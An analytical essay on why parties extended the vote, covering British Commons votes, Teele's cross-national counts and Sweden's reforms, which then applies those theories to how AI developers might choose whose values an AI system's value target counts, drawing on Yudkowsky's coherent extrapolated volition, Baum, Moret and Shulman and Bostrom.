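Fear of revolution explains little about votes for women. Acemoglu and Robinson don't regard the suffragettes' bombs and broken letter boxes as a serious threat of revolution, although the British suffragette Emmeline Pankhurst said that Parliament "never grants reform unless it is terrorised." They add that giving women the vote would not transfer much money from rich to poor, so the rich had less reason to resist and changed values could matter more.

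Przeworski also treats women's suffrage as a separate case, but credits electoral competition instead of values. Basu and colleagues observed that MPs, especially Conservatives, often voted differently on men's and women's suffrage. This fits both views, and it means that general support for or opposition to a large electorate can't explain their votes.

Teele's count of 32 countries splits almost evenly between left, centre and right, which is evidence against a simple ideological explanation. If belief in equality had been the main cause, and the left held that belief more strongly, the left should have had a clear lead.

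The division was even overall but differed between regions. In Latin America, leaders of the left presided over seven of the twelve reforms for which she had information. If the left's total was about eleven, it presided over only about four of the twenty reforms elsewhere. The count also does not account for how long each side was in office. If the right had governed for twice as many years as the left, an equal number of reforms would mean that the left had presided over reforms at twice the rate.

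Teele thinks her electoral explanation also accounts for sudden reversals. Quebec's legislature repeatedly refused women the vote, then accepted reform soon afterwards. She attributes the change to the electoral position of the Liberals, who were vulnerable in 1939 and hoped to win with women's votes. Public values rarely change between one legislative session and the next.

Principle is most convincing as an explanation when a party acts against its expected electoral interest, as most of Spain's Socialists did in 1931. Such cases show that belief can outweigh calculation, but they are a minority among the reforms described so far. Motives are harder to judge when belief and electoral advantage favoured the same choice.

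### Three hundred votes in the House of Commons

The fullest test of the electoral explanation for men's suffrage is by Basu and colleagues, who collected 300 House of Commons votes on the franchise between 1830 and 1918, including votes on proposals that failed. For each of 4,077 MPs, they estimated the share of men he would ideally have allowed to vote.

The analysis began with proposals whose effect was fairly easy to calculate. On 12 July 1839 the Commons rejected a Chartist petition for universal male suffrage by 235 votes to 46. About 19.4 percent of men could vote at the time, and the petition would have raised this to about 99 percent. An MP who preferred a figure above the midpoint of 59.2 percent was closer to the petition than to the existing law and so should have voted for it, while one who preferred a lower figure should have voted against.

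The Commons voted on universal male suffrage again in March 1909, when 59.7 percent of men could vote, so the midpoint was then about 79.4 percent. An MP who voted no in 1839 wanted fewer than 59.2 percent of men to have the vote, so he would have voted no in 1909 too. An MP who voted yes in 1909 would also have voted yes in 1839. But it is unclear how an MP who voted no in 1909 would have voted in 1839, because he might have wanted 70 percent of men to have the vote, or 20 percent.

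Basu and colleagues used 34 votes in this way to infer how MPs would have voted in parliaments where they never sat, so that they could compare men who served decades apart. The method assumes that an MP's preference stayed the same throughout his career. Only 217 MPs, about one in nineteen, cast clearly contradictory votes on these 34 proposals.

The typical Liberal wanted more than 60 percent of men to have the vote in the 1850s, 80 percent by 1884 and nearly all men by 1906. The typical Conservative's preference hardly changed for most of the nineteenth century. The difference between them grew from about 50 percentage points in the late 1840s to more than 80 in the 1890s. It remained above 50 points when Basu and colleagues compared MPs with similar backgrounds and constituencies.

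They explain this by the voters each party could expect to win. Poorer men were likely to want more left-wing policies than existing voters did, and the Liberals were already closer to their views. But a Liberal who moved left to please new voters could lose middle-class supporters to the Conservatives, and one who stayed where he was could face a radical challenger. This dilemma should have been worst where incomes were most unequal.

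To test this, Basu and colleagues used censuses to measure how much earnings differed between men's occupations in each constituency. They compared a highly unequal constituency with a relatively equal one.

| | Difference within the same parliament | Difference including changes over time |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal MPs | 9.0 points lower | 17.9 points lower |
| Conservative MPs | 13.3 points lower | 21.4 points lower |

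MPs in unequal constituencies thus preferred a smaller franchise, regardless of party. The larger figures reflect the long fall in inequality after mid-century, but they may also reflect other changes in those years.

MPs who owned land preferred a franchise about three points smaller than other MPs did. But farming constituencies were not consistently more hostile to reform, which counts against explanations based on a conflict between land and industry, such as Llavador and Oxoby's.

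### Belief, party and the exception of 1867

Party ideology could produce the same gap between Liberals and Conservatives. A man who believed that workers deserved the vote had a good reason to join the Liberals, and he might have supported reform even if he expected to lose his seat as a result. Basu and colleagues show that party discipline doesn't fully explain the gap, since MPs often rebelled on franchise questions and rebels sometimes defied the leaders of both parties. But their estimates describe how MPs voted and don't identify their reasons.

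The differences between constituencies are more useful here because they appear among members of the same party. They are consistent with an electoral motive, if MPs worried about holding unequal seats, but also with a policy motive, if MPs or their wealthy constituents feared higher taxes.

Historians could separate belief from calculation by finding constituencies where local agents expected poor men to vote Conservative. If Liberal MPs there supported reform as strongly as other Liberals did, belief would be the better explanation. Alarian and Zonszein's 2025 survey experiments could vary the expected votes directly, but that method can't be used to study Victorian MPs.

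The 1867 Act doesn't fit the pattern Basu and colleagues found. Their estimates suggest that, until after 1906, fewer than a quarter of Conservative MPs preferred a franchise wider than the one in force in 1867. Yet a Conservative government introduced the bill and gave up its safeguards.

This is partly because the method compares each proposal with the existing law, whereas many Conservatives in 1867 compared Disraeli's bill with what Gladstone would do if it failed. Suppose a Conservative would like 20 percent of men to vote, the existing figure is 19 percent and the bill would raise it to 33 percent. His preference is below the midpoint of 26 percent, so he should vote against the bill. But he may expect the Liberals to return with a bill that admits 30 percent and takes seats away from the counties. That gives him a reason to accept 33 percent with boundaries that suit his party. His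 vote would look like support for a wider franchise, although he was only choosing the version that would do his party less harm.

Acemoglu and Robinson see this damage limitation in the Act, and it makes 1867 an exception only to the rule that parties enfranchise the people they expect to support them. Berlinski and Dewan did not find clear harm from the new borough voters, so the choice looks less reckless than it did to Lord Cranborne, who called the struggle over reform "a battle not of parties, but of classes."

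### Why Conservative MPs changed in 1917

By 1917 most Conservative MPs had accepted votes for all men. Basu and colleagues find that the party shifted because existing MPs changed their votes, rather than because new members replaced them. Most of the English and Welsh Conservatives who had not supported the reform bill of 1909 supported nearly universal male suffrage in 1917, and Conservatives who had entered Parliament more recently supported it at about the same rate.

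MPs' estimated preferences also accounted for less of the variation in their votes, down from almost 80 percent just before the war to about 60 percent in March 1917 and about 50 percent that June.

Basu and colleagues argue that the war made it riskier to deny people the vote. In 1916 the government began to conscript men, many of whom could not vote, and it also needed workers to keep producing weapons. Strikes spread in the spring of 1917, soon after revolution broke out in Russia. Conservatives who refused reform risked unrest and losing the war.

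The dates support this interpretation, but Conservatives may also have felt that soldiers had earned the vote, or hoped that men returning from the war would support a patriotic party. All three motives would have appeared at the same time. The war is therefore good evidence that events outside party competition can change politicians' minds, but weaker evidence that fear changed them.

It is also unclear how far the British case applies elsewhere. Aidt and Jensen find some evidence that war led to suffrage reform in Europe, but in Przeworski's worldwide data the size of a country's armed forces made no difference. Daniel Hicks, cited by Teele, found that the association between war and women's suffrage came mainly from Europe and the Second World War.

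### Threat sets the agenda and calculation sets the terms

Threat and calculation often affect different decisions. Unrest can convince a government that it has to act, but politicians usually set the rent threshold and draw the boundaries, and they have reasons to prefer some terms to others.

In Sweden, a Liberal government fell in 1906 after it failed to pass universal male suffrage. Strikes and demonstrations continued, and the Conservatives under Arvid Lindman then passed their own reform. The political scientist Ruth Collier, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, writes that the Conservatives saw a chance to pass reform on their "own terms." Those terms included extra votes for taxpayers that kept one chamber under Conservative control.

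In 1917 a coalition of Liberals and Social Democrats in Sweden proposed full male suffrage, and the Conservatives used the upper chamber to defeat it. They gave way in 1918, after revolution in Russia, the collapse of Germany and an economic crisis had made protests at home much more alarming. The Conservatives wanted to protect their position throughout, but how much of it they could protect depended on the pressure they were under.

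Calculation can also affect whether unrest leads to reform. The disturbances of 1831 helped reform partly because the party in office, the Whigs, expected to lose less from it than the Tories did. In Chile and the American states, parties made calculations about women's votes when there was no serious threat of revolution.

A party that controls the voting rules seldom excludes its opponents by name. Przeworski counts 239 country-years in which laws denied the vote to supporters of particular parties or ideologies, compared with 14,605 for the usual criteria, such as property and income. Laws barred priests or nuns in 583 country-years and soldiers in 1,003, and these bans may sometimes have helped one party without naming it. A party that wants to exclude its opponents usually has to use another trait that most of them share, such as living in a low-value house.

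## Whether inclusion in an AI's values would follow expected advantage

People who build a powerful AI system to carry out others' wishes have to decide whose wishes count. This resembles deciding who can vote, because the builders may be able to guess which groups would steer the system in a direction the builders like. A system's value target is the set of values or preferences that its builders design it to serve.

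In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed basing an AI's values on all of humankind. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Somebody who knew this and wanted to help would give him box B. Yudkowsky's AI would answer much harder questions in a similar way, by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. This is their extrapolated volition. The people or beings whose extrapolated volition counts are called the extrapolation base, which in this proposal contains every living human.

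The AI would act where these idealised wishes agree, and would consider how strong they are as well as how many people share them. A weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Preventing something would take less agreement than making something specific happen. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting design, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace.

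### Giving people nothing to fight over

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Anyone could make the same demand, so Yudkowsky accepts only advice that still makes sense with the adviser's name removed.

He then imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear that their own mistakes could ruin the future. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American building the AI. They could not persuade him to count only Muslims, so they would ask him to count everyone, and to extrapolate far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky would also advise them to count everyone, though he doesn't expect extrapolation to lead everyone to Islam. The two sides can agree on whom to count because each hopes that more knowledge would change the other's mind.

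Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to find the answer. People agree on a method more easily when nobody knows what result it will give. Uruguay and Ecuador gave women the vote under similar uncertainty about the outcome.

The argument is most persuasive as a reason to include people who could make trouble if the builders left them out. Infants, animals and people not yet born can't build a rival AI. Yudkowsky does count infants, but he lets the first extrapolated majority decide whether to add chimpanzees.

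### Who has standing

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argues that designers cannot avoid choosing whom to count. An AI that follows society's values needs rules for whose values count (standing), how to measure them, and how to combine them. It cannot settle standing by asking society, because it would first have to know whom to ask. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which men had to vote for.

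Some choices about whose values to include have predictable effects. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so excluding children could change an AI's values on that subject. A self-driving car that learns only from its passengers may drive faster and pollute more, harming people outside the car.

A later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024), lists giving standing only to allies as one way to rig such a system. Designers could compare several morally defensible rules, pick the one that produced the result they wanted, and defend it in public with respectable reasons. Their motive would be as hard to prove as Labour's for lowering the voting age. Baum compares such manipulation to voter suppression and to American parties' positions on statehood for the District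 of Columbia, which match their political interests.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret argues that the base for an AI's values should include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, such as animals and possible digital minds. Moret asks what would happen if an AI counted only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it. Everyone else would depend on how much the people who counted cared about them after reflection. Animals would be in that position if only humans counted, and factory farming is a reason to doubt that humans would care enough.

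Moret accepts that most people would probably vote against equal treatment for animals, but replies that the vote would leave out the animals it affected. Moret also concedes that pushing for the wider base could make things worse for animals by provoking a backlash from decision makers who want to count only humans.

Baum explicitly compares choosing whose values an AI should follow to extending suffrage, but neither Baum nor Moret uses theories of why parties extend the vote. The prediction that AI builders would include the groups they expect to agree with them is therefore an inference from the history of suffrage. Nobody has yet chosen whose values a working system would extrapolate.

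### The arithmetic of admission

Suppose two coalitions disagree about what an AI should do. Their values carry weights of 52 and 48, and the AI follows the coalition with more weight. A group with a weight of 20 is currently excluded, and 70 percent of it would side with the second coalition. Including the group would add 6 to the first coalition and 14 to the second, so the second would lead 62 to 58. The first coalition therefore has a reason to keep the group out. It would keep its lead after including the group only if it gained more than 40 percent of the group's weight.

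The calculation changes if the AI divides resources between the coalitions in proportion to their weights. Admitting the group would then cut the first coalition's share from 52 to 48.3 percent, which is much better than losing all control. But the coalition would now lose a little from admitting any group that gave it less than 52 percent support, so it would have reason to oppose more groups, though less strongly in each case.

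Yudkowsky's design requires broad agreement, though he gives no exact threshold. If the AI acted only when 80 percent of the total weight supported a proposal, one with 82 of 100 behind it would pass. If the group of 20 then joined and 30 percent of it agreed, support would fall to 88 of 120, or 73 percent, and the proposal would fail. Under this rule, a coalition that wanted large changes would worry about newcomers who might object, while one that liked things as they were could welcome them.

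If an AI's values reflect how strongly people want things, there may be less pressure to add a group to those whose wishes count. Arbital suggests that vegans would not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because few people would strongly want to hurt animals and a small, determined minority could stop them. Moret thinks this protection is too uncertain to rely on.

The way the AI settles disagreements can also create a reason to exclude people. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to a scheme in which people bargain knowing that a randomly chosen person will take control if they fail to agree. Suppose a good future is worth 1, and 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100. Even if the other 99 percent would all create the good future, failing to agree has an expected value of 0.99 − 1, or −0.01.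 The 1 percent could therefore demand almost anything in return for giving up their hell. Yudkowsky concludes that random selection should not be the fallback, but a builder who kept that rule would have a strong reason to leave such people out.

### Prediction, rivalry and control

McConnaughy's conditions for strategic enfranchisement were information, incentive and capacity. A developer may easily have the capacity, because a company that controls an AI's training can change the AI's target values without a vote, unless a government or a partner can stop it.

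AI companies compete for customers and investors rather than votes, and governments and political parties may compete over what the companies' systems do. A developer far ahead of its rivals would, like a dominant party, have little reason to look for allies. A developer that needed money, chips or legal permission from others could offer to include their values in its AI in return.

Even counting everyone's values can leave a motive for conflict. Baum imagines one country building an advanced AI to follow the values of all living people while another invests in weapons. The second country could then kill the first country's population so that only its own people's values remained. A rule that also counted the dead would weaken this motive, but the designers would have to think of it beforehand.

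Animals and infants cannot reward or threaten a developer, so they would need customers, employees or legislators to demand their inclusion, much as existing voters demanded votes for women in programmatic enfranchisement.

The table compares voters with people or other beings whose values an AI counts.

| | Voters | Those whose values an AI counts |
|---|---|---|
| What they must do | register and cast a ballot | possibly nothing, if the AI can infer their values |
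| What counts | the choice they make | in Yudkowsky's proposal, the choice they would make after reflection |
| Weight | usually one vote each | whatever the designers set |
| Power over those who admitted them | they can vote against them later | none, unless the value target can change |
| Growth in numbers | births, migration and new laws | also copying, if digital minds count |

Unlike a party, a developer would not have to pay to get its supporters to the polls, because it could count people who never took part. But it also could not rely on its opponents to stay at home, as some Conservatives relied on theirs to do in 1867.

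### Forecasting what people would want after reflection

A group that sides with the second coalition today might side with the first if it knew more. The coalitions' own members could change their minds too, so neither coalition could be sure that the weights would still be 52 and 48. A coalition that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether it needs new allies, so it has less reason to choose the base for advantage.

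This holds only if the coalitions are uncertain about their own strength as well as about the newcomers. Suppose the 52-48 split is certain, and the group is equally likely to give either side 70 percent of its weight. The first coalition would still refuse to admit the group, because it is already winning and would be accepting an even chance of defeat while gaining nothing it needs. The second would still want to admit the group, because it is losing.

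Yudkowsky tried to discourage such forecasts. He warned against arguing over whether extrapolated volition would favour Democrats or Republicans, and asked members of his mailing list to donate $10 to his institute for 48 hours of speculation about the results.

But an AI that could carry out the extrapolation might also be able to make the forecast. Yudkowsky thinks the wishes of a whole population could be easier to predict than those of one person. He imagines an AI that is 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on something. A developer with such a system could compare the results with and without a particular group, which Disraeli could not do in 1867.

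The builders must therefore decide whether to look at the result before the AI acts on it. Looking could prevent a disaster, but it could also tempt them to change the base until they liked the result. Yudkowsky calls searching for a solution that suits the programmer "gerrymandering", and would allow about three attempts. If each possible base has an even chance of favouring the developer, a developer who can try only one has a 50 percent chance of a favourable result. Choosing among three raises the chance to 87.5 percent, and choosing among sixteen raises it above 99.99 percent.

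Yudkowsky also considers a "Last Judge", an outsider who would look at the result and could only approve it or stop the AI. This is safer than letting the programmers edit the result, but it works only if the programmers cannot try another base after each refusal.

### Groups that a developer could create

Political parties have to look for people who share their views, but an AI developer might be able to create such people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that digital minds could multiply as fast as computer hardware became available. If these minds had equal political rights, they could soon form an enormous majority.

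In the earlier example, the second coalition could turn its 52–48 defeat into a 53–52 victory by making five loyal copies with a weight of 1 each. The first coalition could respond by making its own copies, and the side that could afford more hardware would win. Neither would need to guess how the new minds would vote, because it could choose their views in advance.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If one person with a voting weight of 1 makes 99 copies, each of the 100 has a weight of 0.01, so nobody gains by copying. But each copy may have interests of its own, and it gets only a hundredth of an ordinary person's weight. The rule also doesn't settle what weight to give a digital mind that is not a copy of anyone.

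Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to exclude AIs just because they would outvote humans, and compares such exclusion to white South Africans' disfranchisement of the Black majority under apartheid. Shulman and Bostrom consider protecting humans in a different way, by creating a majority of digital minds that want to uphold human rights and institutions. This would be an extreme form of strategic enfranchisement, since the builders would design the voters to vote a certain way, although many people might approve of the purpose.

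Moret's proposal adds new beings to the base as they come into existence. Those already in the base influence which beings the AI creates, knowing that the newcomers will count too. Moret prefers this to a rule that tells the AI to satisfy whoever will exist after it acts, because under that rule the AI could fill the world with minds that want something trivial. But foresight may not be enough to prevent abuse. A majority could use it to create only minds that agreed with it, much as club members in earlier models considered whom new members would admit next.

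### A choice without a next election

Elections gave parties repeated chances to reconsider who could vote, and a party that became vulnerable could court people it had earlier refused. If an AI's first value target were permanent, an excluded group could never benefit from such a change. The developer would also have no reason to seek the gratitude of the people it included, because they could not reward it later.

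Permanence would help the groups inside the base, though, because they would not have to remain useful to anyone to keep their place. Black Southerners, by contrast, lost protection as Republicans came to need them less. If inclusion were permanent, the first choice of whom to include would matter more to everyone, and groups would have more reason to fight over it.

Yudkowsky's starting design is not permanent in this sense, because an extrapolated majority could rewrite it. He calls it "a real possibility" that 80 percent of humanity would vote to disfranchise the other 20 percent. He still refuses to write fixed rights into the first version, because he expects programmers to get some of them wrong. Today's AI models are more like repeated elections, since developers replace them often and an excluded group can press its case before the next version.

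### Weights as a limited franchise

The first coalition in the example can stay ahead without excluding the group of 20 completely, as long as it gives the group a weight below 10. With a weight of 8, the group adds 2.4 to the first coalition and 5.6 to the second, and the first wins 54.4 to 53.6. The developer could then truthfully say that its AI counts everyone. Sweden's Conservatives did something similar with taxpayers' extra votes.

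Some unequal weights may be reasonable. Baum mentions a proposal to weight the values of non-humans by their sophistication, and few people would give an insect the same weight as a person. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes the idea of giving wiser and kinder people more weight, saying it "smacks of disenfranchisement". Whoever defined wisdom could favour people who already agreed with them. A weight just low enough to keep the existing majority in control would be more suspicious than one that followed from a general rule the designers announced beforehand.

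### Public input and political pressure

Developers already choose whose values shape their models, usually on a much smaller scale. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that attempts to align AI with human values tend to rely on combining different people's values, often implicitly.

Some companies have asked the public what values an AI should have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the country's population, to propose rules for an AI and vote on them. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on an exercise in which about 1,000 people from several countries judged a model's possible answers to questions about values. OpenAI compared their judgements with its Model Spec, which describes how its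 models should behave, and adopted some of the changes they suggested.

Using a representative sample makes it harder for a company to consult only people who agree with it. A sample of only Americans still leaves out most of the world, but cost and convenience could explain that just as well as expected advantage could. The companies decided what to do with the answers after seeing them. A developer could therefore consult a fair sample and still adopt only the suggestions it liked, so the suggestions it rejects are better evidence of its motives than its choice of participants.

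Governments have also taken an interest in models' values. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Critics of left-wing views on subjects such as race and gender call them "woke". The order required federal agencies to buy only language models that followed principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that could distort a model's answers. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the principles into their contracts.

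The order is good evidence that a governing party cares about the values in AI models and will use its buying power to influence them. It is weaker evidence about inclusion, because it concerns what models say rather than whose values they should take into account. The administration may sincerely believe that models lean left, and it would also benefit if they stopped expressing views that its supporters dislike. A clearer test of its motives would be whether it enforced the same principles as strictly against a model that leaned right.

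### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence for the prediction would be a developer's private estimate of how a group would change an AI's behaviour, made before deciding whether to include that group. The evidence would be more convincing if the developer reversed its decision when the estimate changed. Further support would come from rules that excluded one group for a supposed lack of knowledge or maturity but admitted an equally uninformed group whose views the developer preferred.

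A developer would provide evidence against the prediction if it included a group it expected to oppose its values when nobody was pressing it to do so. It would also provide such evidence if it published its rule before calculating the results and kept to the rule after finding them unwelcome. If outside pressure explained most decisions to include a group, the case would look more like programmatic enfranchisement.

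Researchers could test the prediction now by adapting Alarian and Zonszein's experiments on votes for noncitizens. They could ask people whether an AI should count the values of children, foreigners or digital minds, and randomly vary which political side each group would favour. If support for including a group rose when it favoured the respondent's side, partisan expectations would be affecting opinions about whose values an AI should count, as they affect opinions about who should vote. A study of AI developers would be more useful than one of the general public, because developers are closer to making the decision. But people may answer a survey differently from how they would act if control of a powerful system were at stake.
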